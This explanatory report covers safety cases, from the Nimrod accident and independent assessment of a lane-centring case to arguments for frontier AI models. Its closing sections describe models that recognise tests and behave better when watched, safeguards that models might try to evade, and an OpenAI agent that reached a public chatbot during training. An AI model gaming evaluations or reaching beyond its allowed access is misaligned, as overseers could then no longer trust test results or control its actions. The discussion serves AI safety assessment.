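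There is a practical reason for keeping some probabilities in the argument. An airliner's critical systems may fail no more than about once in a billion hours, which would take around 115,000 years to show by testing alone. Prior confidence in a system reduces the testing needed, as it did for automated cars, but that confidence has to come from the argument. Unless it is expressed as a number, it is impossible to calculate how much testing is needed.

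The reply explains why a number is useful but doesn't supply the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. The prior confidence is still somebody's judgement, and for the cars it changed the amount of testing needed almost sevenfold. A team can reasonably use such figures to plan testing or to find the weakest part of a case. It shouldn't set a pass mark for the whole argument, because people would then work on raising the score.

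### The Nimrod safety case

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wanted safety cases to start from how the system could hurt someone, as hazard analysis does.

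On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that the work was finished. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger.

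He recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", making them short, and having people who know the aircraft write them. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby also accept that confirmation bias is a valid concern, and propose defeaters as the remedy. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk to software-certification specialists, adds that struggling to write a case can be valuable because it makes engineers understand the system.

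Defeaters are a good answer to Leveson's criticism if somebody other than the author looks for them, since an author can list the doubts that are easiest to refute. They would have helped less with the Nimrod failure, where the open hazards were already listed. A rule that blocks the top claim while any doubt is open would have helped there only if nobody could get round it by relabelling the hazards.

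It is harder to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, a 2017 study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, draws on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It identifies seven claimed benefits and gives the evidence for and against each. Published experience and interviews can show that engineers find the work useful, but not how many accidents would have happened without it.

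Accident records don't settle the question either. Cullen's reforms introduced offshore safety cases and also moved responsibility for safety offshore from the energy department to HSE, so either change could explain a later fall in accidents. Regulators certify airliners mainly against detailed standards, and airliners have an excellent safety record. This shows that an industry can be very safe without relying on safety cases, but not that safety cases add nothing. The best-supported reason to write a safety case is the more modest one that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack.

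### AI as a critic

Finding defeaters seems a better job for a language model than writing the case. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) argues that a false defeater creates unnecessary doubt, which is safer than unnecessary confidence. The engineer can reject it. This is true of each objection on its own, but a model that finds nothing wrong can also make a reviewer search less carefully, as happened to the breast-screening readers.

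The early studies used models that are now several generations old. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, such as what kinds of defeater exist. Two experts rated the answers from 1 (correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. For some questions the model had to make up a claim and a defeater for it, but it never had to find faults in a real safety case, so the study mostly tested its knowledge of the notation. The same group later turned the rules of the notation into prompts for finding defeaters.

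*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Lutz and two colleagues, 2024) tested an even older model, GPT-3.5, on claims about real systems. Of these, 61 came from a case for the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and 6 were about whether a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission. People had already found 123 defeaters for these claims. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17.

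The defeaters the model missed tended to question an assumption hidden in the claim. One of the collider claims depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not generate that defeater.

GPT-3.5 also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the drone's analysts had missed, including attacks by birds, which do happen. But some of its suggestions were far-fetched, such as budget constraints, and the study didn't report what share were useless. It scored the model on the human defeaters it matched. The model also received one claim at a time, so it couldn't find a fault like the one in S-09, which lies between two claims that each look reasonable.

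Viger's study is more informative about working engineers. Three reviewers assessed 171 AI-generated defeaters, and eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases. He doesn't name the model in his slides.

- The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases.
- About 52% stated concretely what was wrong, where and why.
- About 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant.
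- People alone found about 23% of the defeaters in the user study, and the model alone found about 30%.

If the last two figures are shares of one combined list, the people would have come up with about 70% of it without the model. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass, which fits the argument that engineers should finish their analysis before they open an AI draft. Some of Viger's collaborators work for Critical Systems Labs, which has since built the method into a product, so an independent trial would be welcome.

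Bloomfield had less encouraging results when he asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to look for defeaters in claims from the Hardens project. They produced similar core lists, with items such as faulty tools and incomplete requirements. They found the general class that contained what he judged to be the key defeater, but not the defeater itself. He warned that long, persuasive lists can swamp the important issues and replace actual thinking, and called the process "somewhat addictive". He also tried to estimate the number of undiscovered defeaters from the overlap between the two lists, but said the result wasn't meaningful.

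### LLMs as Judges

In *LLMs as Judges* (November 2025), Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had four models carry out full reviews, rather than only search for defeaters. The models reviewed four published cases: a lane management system, Baidu Apollo's trajectory prediction, an infusion pump and a messaging server. Each review assessed one of four criteria: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is clear and complete, or whether it stands up to criticism. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, there were 960 reviews.

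One of the researchers rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was. These are the averages, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Clear instructions helped every model, but the averages don't show that the reviews scored better for being informative than for being useful. With instructions, their usefulness in criticising the argument ranged from 2.70 to 3.55, around the middle of the scale.

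The models also gave each case a score, and they agreed with one another about as often as they would have by chance. A team that asks one model whether its case is good enough could therefore get a different answer from the next. (The models' average scores were fairly similar, which makes the disagreement easy to miss.)

Some of the models' mistakes were simple. The infusion-pump case uses the label G3 for two different goals, one with supporting evidence and one without, but Gemini reported that neither had any. All four models sometimes overlooked unfinished goals and repeated labels, which ordinary software could find every time. They also objected to documents that the case mentions but that they hadn't been given.

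Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't measure what share the models found. The Baidu Apollo case shows why this matters. The sample objection they print, from DeepSeek-R1, is about whether the same test logs can support two different goals. The objection is fair, but it doesn't mention the case's impossible requirement of one-millimetre accuracy. A better test would plant known faults, as in the hazard-list example, count the false alarms, and measure the time engineers spend on them.

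These four models are also out of date, and newer ones may do much better. Someone would still have to rule on a stronger critic's objections, because whether an objection matters often depends on facts outside the argument or on a choice between risks. In the lane-centring study, for example, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues set a 30-centimetre threshold to stop the detector from mistaking debris or worn scraps of paint for a lane marking. An AI critic could sensibly object that on an old road, those scraps may be all that is left of the real line. Lowering the threshold would help there but could also make the car steer by debris. An engineer has to find out how common each situation is, decide which error is more dangerous and sign the decision.

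## How independent assessors examine the case and decide

An independent assessor, rather than the engineers who write a safety case and sign its decisions, should judge whether the case is sound. The assessor is a person or body outside the development team that examines the case and reports on it. Somebody else then uses the report to decide whether the car may go on sale.

In the example below, the lane-centring team has kept version 2.3 of its detector and added the runtime monitor that warns the driver of long gaps. The assessor's findings are fictional.

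### How independent the assessor has to be

ISO 26262 calls its checks confirmation measures. A confirmation review examines a document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case. A functional safety audit examines whether the team followed its process, and a functional safety assessment judges whether the product is safe in the standard's sense. The 2018 edition has four levels of independence:

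| Level | Who may do the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The standard only recommends the check, but whoever does it can't be the author |
| I1 | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different direct manager |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

A functional safety assessment requires independence level I2 for ASIL C and I3 for ASIL D. The review of the hazard analysis requires I3 whatever the rating. Otherwise, a team that underrated a hazard would also lower the independence of the review most likely to catch the mistake.

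R. Mensah approved test record TR-0147 and decided on the AI-drafted hazards, so Mensah can't assess either. But even I3 allows an assessor from another department of the same company. An outside firm is more independent of the project, but the developer usually chooses and pays it, and may not hire it again after a bad report. The contract should therefore fix the fee in advance, let the assessor choose what to examine, and require the full report to go directly to whoever decides on the case.

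The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends reviewing the safety case throughout development, ideally with the people who will later accept it. They may not want to approve an unfinished argument, but they can confirm that they see no serious flaw so far. Assessors who take part should point out faults but leave the repairs to the team, so that they don't later have to judge their own work.

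### Understanding the argument

The GSN standard includes a staged review method by Tim Kelly of the University of York. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks its form, then whether it explains enough to be judged, and then whether the reasons are good enough. An audit of the evidence follows. If the case fails one step badly, the reviewer may as well stop there, because an argument can look weak when its author has just explained it poorly.

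According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, reviewers too often have to search the documents for the argument, so their first rounds of comments are about presentation. An assessor can start by writing the main claim, the reasons and the assumptions on a single page and asking the case's authors whether it is right. The case isn't ready if two authors correct the page in opposite ways.

The assessor checks the form of the case for circular arguments, unsupported claims, and evidence that no claim uses. Software can do some of this. The next step is to find what the author left out, which needs a person. For example, the lane-centring case claims that the driver responds to the monitor's warning in time. The assessor can't judge that claim until the author states how much time the driver has, at what speed and on how sharp a bend.

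Assessors should write down their own doubts before they read the team's list of defeaters, for the same reason engineers should finish their analysis before they read an AI draft. The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* each read the case and noted their concerns before any structured analysis. The review took about four person-months.

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) proposes comparing a new argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case. This could reveal a missing branch, such as one on maintenance, but not a hazard unique to the new car. Engineers have put considerable effort into writing these safety cases, but systematic methods for evaluating them are underdeveloped, according to the paper.

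### Testing whether the reasons are enough

Kelly's fourth step tests the reasoning in six ways. The faults in this table are invented:

| Test | Question | Fault in a lane-centring case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the reasons cover the whole claim? | The claim is about all highways, but every test drive was sunny |
| Dependency | Are separate pieces of evidence really separate? | The road test and the simulation use the same wrong camera calibration |
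| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too loose? | The function is safe "when markings are adequate" |
| Directness | Is the evidence about the product, or only about the process? | Certificates show that the labellers had training, but nobody checked their labels |
| Relevance | Is the evidence about this claim? | A test of version 2.3 supports a claim about version 2.4 |
| Robustness | Would a small change in the evidence overturn the claim? | The lower limit on recall is 0.911 and the requirement is 0.910 |

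A narrow pass at 0.911, with every doubtful marking counted as a miss, may be more convincing than a comfortable pass at 0.940 from a test that left the doubtful markings out.

The assessor should name the specific fault in each comment, for example "no evidence for wet roads" rather than "insufficient argument", so that the author knows what to do next.

The hardest part of the assessment is looking for facts that the case leaves out. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that a good case can't be selective about its evidence, and that only a reviewer who knows the field well will notice an omission. For lane centring, the assessor could ask for failed and abandoned test runs, customer complaints about an older car with the same camera, and any internal report in which someone argued against release. If the team can't produce any failed runs, the assessor should find out whether it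 keeps them.

### Following links to the raw evidence

The assessor next has to check that the evidence exists and supports the claims that cite it. Suppose the case contains 400 trace links. The assessor picks 60 at random and follows each to the file at the other end. A link counts as broken if the file is missing, its hash doesn't match, or its contents don't support the claim. None of the 60 is broken. (These numbers are invented too.)

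There could still be quite a few broken links among the other 340. If 18 of the 400 were broken, the assessor would find none of them whenever all 18 happened to be outside the sample:

```
18 broken    340/400 × 339/399 × ... × 323/383    = 5.0%
19 broken    the same × 322/382                   = 4.2%
```

The assessor can be 95% confident that no more than 18 of the 400 links are broken. If one link in the sample had been broken, that limit would have been 28. To be 95% confident that all 400 links are sound, the assessor would have to check 380 of them and find none broken.

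Some links also matter far more than others. If the only broken link is the one between TEST-0912 and the model file in the car, a random sample of 60 links has an 85% chance of missing it. An assessor therefore also picks links by risk, such as those that support the most severe hazards, those that many claims share, and those changed just before submission.

An assessor who picks 25 links this way and draws the random sample from the remaining 375 should report the two results separately, because links chosen for their importance don't represent the rest. The team shouldn't choose any of the links or see the selection in advance.

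To find missing links, the assessor can trace forwards from a hazard, or list the software on a finished car's computers and check whether the safety case mentions all of it. Sampling from a list of existing links cannot reveal the missing ones.

### Repeating tests and interviewing the authors

An assessor can rarely repeat every test, so it makes sense to choose those that support the most important claims. TEST-0912 is a good choice because it is easy to repeat. The assessor takes the model file from a finished car, runs it on the original images with the recorded settings, and should find the same 22,704 markings out of 24,000.

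Suppose the rerun finds 22,690. Recall hardly changes, from 0.946 to 0.945, and the test still passes. But the model, images and settings are the same, so the count shouldn't have changed by 14 unless the team had already shown that small variations are normal on this hardware. The car may have a different software library from the one in the record, and the next difference might matter more.

A rerun on the same images also repeats any mistake in their labels, so the assessor should have someone relabel a random sample of images without seeing the original labels.

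The assessor can also run a new test, such as a drive on a route the team didn't choose. Twenty drives are too few to confirm a very low failure rate, but one long gap on an ordinary sunny highway would be reason to question the claim.

Interviews show whether people work the way the documents describe. The assessor should talk separately to the safety manager and the engineers who ran the tests and labelled the images, and ask each to go through one real decision with the records open. Asking which part of the case they trust least also helps. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group observes that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince. The assessor should check their answers against the records, because engineers can be wrong to worry, or confident without knowing what happened at another site.

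### Questions about AI-drafted items

Provenance and validation records should let the assessor check how the team used AI drafts. There are three main questions.

Assessors first check whether the engineers did their own analysis before they opened the draft. The file history should show a finished list of hazards from before then. If the list changed an hour after the draft arrived and now uses the same phrases, the engineers may have copied from the draft. If they did, the estimate of missing hazards based on the overlap between the two lists is worthless.

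The assessor should then ask what the engineers rejected, and read the original entries along with the reasons. A case with no rejections needs explaining. Suppose engineers on the team's earlier projects rejected 5% of drafted entries, but this time they accepted or corrected all 120:

```
0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.002
```

If the drafts were no better than before and each entry was independent, this would happen about once in 500 projects. There may be a harmless reason. The tool may have improved, or somebody may have deleted the bad entries before the formal review. It is also possible that nobody read the list properly. The assessor can find out by reviewing a sample of the entries afresh, starting with those that have the highest severity. (A team that knows about this question could invent a few rejections, so the assessor should check that they are real.)

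Finally, the assessor needs to know how the team measured its reviewers' ability to catch errors. If the reviewers caught all 20 errors a colleague planted, their true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The assessor should also check that the planted errors resembled the tool's real mistakes.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats the qualification of tools that produce evidence as an important part of the audit. The aviation software standard DO-178C separates tools whose output becomes part of the final product from tools that only assist development. An AI tool that drafts hazard descriptions is in the second group, but if it omits a hazard, the aircraft or car may still lack a necessary safeguard.

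### Grading the findings

A list of 70 findings is of little use to the person deciding unless it shows which ones could change the decision. In *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), a group from Waymo proposes scoring each claim once for procedural support, meaning that the company has specified a process, and once for implementation support, meaning that it can show that people apply the process. The status of each piece of evidence gets a separate score.

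For the claim that no test road appears in the training data, the team may have a clear written rule, and so a good procedural score, but be able to show that it applied the rule to only 400 of the 600 drives. A single score could hide that difference. Schnelle and colleagues intend their scores mainly to help a company decide what to improve, and don't regard them as conclusive about the whole case.

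For the decision itself, the assessor might grade findings by their consequences:

| Finding | Grade | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of the model in the finished car doesn't match TR-0147 | Blocking | Nobody can accept the case until the team explains the difference and tests the right model |
| Only 6 of the 600 verification drives were on pale concrete | Limiting | The function must stay off on concrete roads until the team has tested it there |
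| Two requirements have the same number | Minor | The team corrects it in the next edition |

The number of findings matters less than their grades. Fifty duplicate numbers are less serious than one untested model. But many small mistakes in one test report give assessors a reason to trust that report less and to repeat more of the tests that the same people ran.

### What current rules require

Which rules apply depends on whether the driver or the car is responsible for driving. Lane centring assists a driver, so carmakers use ISO 26262 for faults in its electronics. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with an assurance argument for the AI elements of a road vehicle. It doesn't replace the confirmation measures in ISO 26262.

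UL 4600 is written for products that operate without a human driver. It lists topics the safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance. Diemert notes in the *Journal of System Safety* that ISO 26262, UL 4600 and the railway standard EN 50126 all require an assurance case.

The United Nations now has rules for fully automated driving as well. The Inside Global Tech post *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules do not cover driver assistance such as lane keeping. Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the relevant authority reviews the safety case. They must also have a safety management system, which is how the company organises itself and the procedures it follows to manage safety.

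The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted them on 24 June 2026, in two separate votes under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, explains the difference:

- Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle from one country can be sold in the others without further controls.
- Under the 1998 agreement, whose parties include the US, Canada and China, countries don't have to recognise one another's approvals.

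The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July. It takes effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object, which would take 13 of the 62. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027. (WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote, which doesn't fit this timetable.)

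The 1998 version doesn't settle what American law will require. When NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft in January, it left open how the US position might relate to any future domestic action. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026.

The UN rules leave much to assessors' judgement. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Even the comparison with a human driver is open to interpretation. Proposed guidance on the same site would let manufacturers compare the system with data on real drivers, a model of good driving behaviour, or both, without presuming that any approach is better.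 Manufacturers would have to explain their choice.

This flexibility is sensible, because a fixed set of tests would encourage manufacturers to design cars to pass those tests. But two authorities could reach different decisions about the same car, and under the 1958 agreement, approval from the more lenient one could open the market in many countries. A guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), due before the forum in November 2026, is meant to make authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules consistently.

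Some details of the assessment are still changing. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation tool. It also clarifies which provisions apply when an assessor uses track tests to confirm the results. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group expects to finish a second phase of amendments by January 2029.

### What published vehicle assessments covered

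Three companies have announced outside assessments of their safety cases for automated vehicles. All three accounts come from companies involved in the work.

| Company | Assessor | What the assessor examined | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, robotaxis | TÜV SÜD | How Waymo manages and assesses its safety case | The programme follows an industry best practice and satisfies ISO 15026-2 |
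| Aurora, lorries | Edge Case | The structure of the whole safety case and a sample of its claims | The case is well structured, in line with best practice and actively maintained |
| Einride, lorries | RISE | The safety case, company processes and governance | Einride completed the audit successfully |

ISO 15026-2 is a general standard for assurance cases. According to Waymo (2025), TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies on writing claims, finding evidence and running the programme, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a proper process and uses it. It isn't a finding that the cars are safe enough, because a company can follow a good process and still reach a wrong conclusion.

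The Aurora assessment examined the content in more depth. Edge Case spent three months on it, had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff, and chose which claims to examine. In its press release, Edge Case reports that facts support Aurora's claims. But it doesn't state how many claims there were, how many it sampled or what faults it found, so an outsider can't do the same calculation for Aurora that the assessor did for the 400 links.

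The top claim in Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* is that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. Edge Case's review of the structure and a sample of claims supports that top claim less directly than the release implies by referring to readiness for America's highways. Aurora was already expanding its driverless network when it hired Edge Case, so the assessment can't have been a condition of starting driverless operations.

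Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. The release discloses this and adds that he has no part in choosing projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. That may well be true, but an assessor without this connection would have been easier to trust. Edge Case could reduce the doubt by publishing its findings.

The requirements of the Swedish transport regulator's trial scheme defined the scope of Einride's audit. *Independently assessing the safety case for our autonomous trucks* also offers the audit as reassurance to regulators elsewhere, but only for similar operating environments. A regulator with different roads or winters would have to check whether the evidence covers them.

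### The decision

The assessor makes a recommendation, but someone else makes the decision. An ISO 26262 assessment report recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. At Aurora, an internal Safety Review Board of senior leaders and executives can approve or reject a safety case, according to Future Transport News' *The Lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora*. The board can let operations go ahead within the scope of the case, impose conditions or restrictions on them, or postpone them. Because a delay also hurts the executives, there is good reason to give them the assessor's report unedited and to record their answer to each serious finding.

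It is useful to separate a case that nobody can judge yet from one that has failed:

| Decision | When it fits | Lane-centring example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | No open finding could change the decision | Only duplicate numbers and similar faults remain |
| Accept with conditions | A restriction removes the risk that the evidence doesn't cover | The function stays off on concrete roads |
| Return | Important evidence is missing or unreliable | The model in the car isn't the one the team tested |
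| Refuse | The evidence shows that the claim is false, and no practical restriction would help | Drivers in the trial often reacted too late to the monitor's warning |

A condition has to reduce risk in practice. A warning such as "Drivers should take care on concrete roads" does little, because few drivers will read or remember it. Using a map to keep the function switched off on those roads is better, but the map then becomes part of the safety case and needs its own evidence.

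Suppose the team finds that the wrong hash came from a file left over from a prototype, installs the right model and shows that the new hash matches. The decision might then read:

```
ACCEPTANCE DECISION AD-07

Decision        accept with conditions
Covers          lane centring with detector 2.3 and monitor 1.1,
                on sunny highways
Condition 1     off on concrete roads; map lock tested before sale
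Condition 2     production line checks the model's hash in every car
Accepted risk   spilt sand or debris may hide the markings
If not met      sales stop until the condition is met
Decided by      L. Ferreira, head of vehicle safety, 2 June 2026
Advice          assessor's report 14, attached in full
Expires         2 June 2027
```

Ferreira is responsible for the decision, including the accepted risk, and the assessor is responsible for an honest and competent report. The manufacturer remains responsible for the car after both have signed, just as an offshore operator remains responsible for its platform after the regulator's acceptance. If the assessor missed the problem on concrete roads, the manufacturer would still have to fix it.

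### What reopens acceptance

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, name three things that can challenge a safety case during a system's life: new regulations, new safety evidence and changes to the design. For lane centring, retraining the detector changes the design, while a report that drivers let go of the wheel more often than the trials suggested is new evidence.

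The draft UN rules require manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report critical and significant occurrences after release, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Before the first sale, a carmaker can set similar triggers for reopening the safety case for lane centring. Any crash that happens while lane centring is steering should reopen the case at once. For less serious events, the carmaker has to allow for chance variation in how often they occur.

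Suppose the case claims that the monitor warns of a long gap at most once in 10,000 hours, and customers' cars drive 200,000 hours a month. That allows an average of 20 warnings a month. If the true rate is exactly at the limit and the warnings are independent:

```
chance of 21 or more in a month    44%
chance of 29 or more in a month    3.4%
```

A trigger at 21 would needlessly reopen the case almost every other month, while a trigger at 29 would do so about once in two and a half years. The carmaker should also look at where the warnings occur, because fifteen in one week under the same bridge need attention even if the monthly total is low.

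The function can sometimes stay on while the case is reopened. If the reason is a new law about record-keeping, the cars can keep using the function while the team updates the case. If the reason is a crash that the team can't explain, the person who accepted the case should be able to suspend the function in every car the same day. The assessor then follows the trace links from the changed or doubtful item and examines the claims that depend on it, along with any accepted risk that the new evidence makes harder to accept.

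Regulators are still working out what should happen when a whole fleet fails at once. A faulty software update can reach thousands of cars overnight, and all of them may fail in the same way. On 2 October 2026, the European Commission proposed amending the UN rules to require an emergency recovery plan for such failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

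## Safety cases for frontier AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases for frontier models too, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. The lane detector does one job on one kind of road, whereas a frontier model may be used both to help a pupil with an essay and to repair a bank's software. Much of what made the lane-centring case possible is missing for these models.

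### What changes with a general-purpose model

Engineers could describe the operating context of lane centring in a few lines. A developer can state where a frontier model runs and who has access to it, but can't list everything people will ask it to do. The safety case therefore has to make a narrower claim than "the model is safe". A usable claim might be that, in the public chat service with its filters on, the model gives an untrained person no significant help in making a chemical weapon. The developer needs a separate claim for when its own staff use the same model to write code, because the filters may be off and the model can change the company's systems.

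*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers first examine small subsystems and argue that each is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. One subsystem might be an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) together with the classifier that checks its output. Developers would then look for harm that could arise only when subsystems interact.

The lane-centring team wrote its requirements before training a detector to meet them, whereas frontier developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do. Users may later discover other abilities with better instructions or tools. A hazard analysis done before training can easily miss an ability that nobody expected.

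A good test result may also mean less, because a frontier model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

### The main forms of argument

Most arguments about frontier models take one of these forms or combine them:

| Argument | Example claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't carry out a serious cyberattack | Failure on necessary steps, with skilled testers trying to make it succeed | Instructions, tools or extra training that bring out the ability |
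| Safeguards | The model could help an attacker, but the safeguards stop it | Determined attempts to defeat the safeguards | An attack that the testers didn't try |
| Disposition | The model could cause the harm but won't try to | Evidence from its training, its behaviour and its internal workings | Good behaviour only when the model recognises a test |

The simplest argument is inability, which claims that the model cannot carry out the harmful task. Nobody can safely test a whole catastrophe, so the developer tests steps that the task would require. The claim has good support if the model fails an essential step however hard skilled people try to help it, but almost none if the model has only failed once with a plain prompt. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) called inability probably the cleanest argument for the models of the time, but warned that developers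 would need other arguments as capabilities grew.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that safeguards make it safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Safeguards may include containment, which limits what the model can reach, and monitoring, which is meant to detect harmful behaviour in time to stop it. The safety case has to show that these safeguards work even if the model tries to get round them.

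Disposition is the hardest to support, because the developer has to show what the model will do in situations nobody has tested. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how much such an argument involves. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The argument has four claims:

- training has made the model good at debate;
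- a model that is good at debate is mostly honest;
- it won't become much less honest while in use;
- the setting can tolerate some errors.

Debate scores can support the first claim but not the second, which needs a reason to believe that winning debates requires honesty. The last claim limits where the argument applies. "Mostly honest" may be enough for a research assistant whose mistakes people will catch, but not where one lie could do irreversible harm. The paper presents the argument as a sketch and lists the research needed to make it convincing.

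### When a model recognises a test

In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers changed who a model thought it was talking to but kept the tasks the same. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI-company employees. The effects were small on average. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognised the person, but the researchers could no longer see this in newer models.

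Even a moderate chance of recognition can make a clean result nearly worthless. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model would behave dangerously when unobserved. A test catches 90% of such models if they don't recognise it, and a safe model always passes. Now suppose that a dangerous model has an 80% chance of recognising the test and behaving well (all these numbers are invented):

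```
It can't recognise the test
  chance that a dangerous model passes    0.10
  doubt after a pass    0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95)  = 0.5%

It has an 80% chance of recognising the test
  chance that a dangerous model passes    0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.82
  doubt after a pass    0.05 × 0.82 / (0.05 × 0.82 + 0.95)  = 4.1%
```

In the second case the test has barely reduced the doubt. Running more tests of the same kind won't help much if the model recognises those too.

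Experts disagree about how to assess models that can recognise tests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An assessor could reasonably ask for both samples of ordinary use and tests that look for new problems in advance, along with the developer's own estimate of how often the model recognises its tests.

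### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

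A safety case that begins at release would come too late for some risks that arise during training. In one incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover staff or customer use of the finished model.

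IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior OpenAI managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to take it seriously. However, everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to finish the run.

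By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release to customers. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. An outsider would need to read a safety case to judge whether its argument holds.

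### Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic also published reviews of the report by its own staff and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR received the report both with and without redactions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both versions can check whether the redactions mislead the public.

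Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. This part of the report has eight main claims, and the third is that the models very probably have no serious hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Four sub-claims support it:

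```
Claim 3  Serious, general, hidden misalignment is very unlikely
├─ 3.1   Experience with earlier models           unlikely
├─ 3.2   Experience with adversarially designed
│        training                                 somewhat unlikely
├─ 3.3   How Anthropic trained these models       somewhat unlikely
└─ 3.4   Anthropic's assessment of their alignment

unlikely
```

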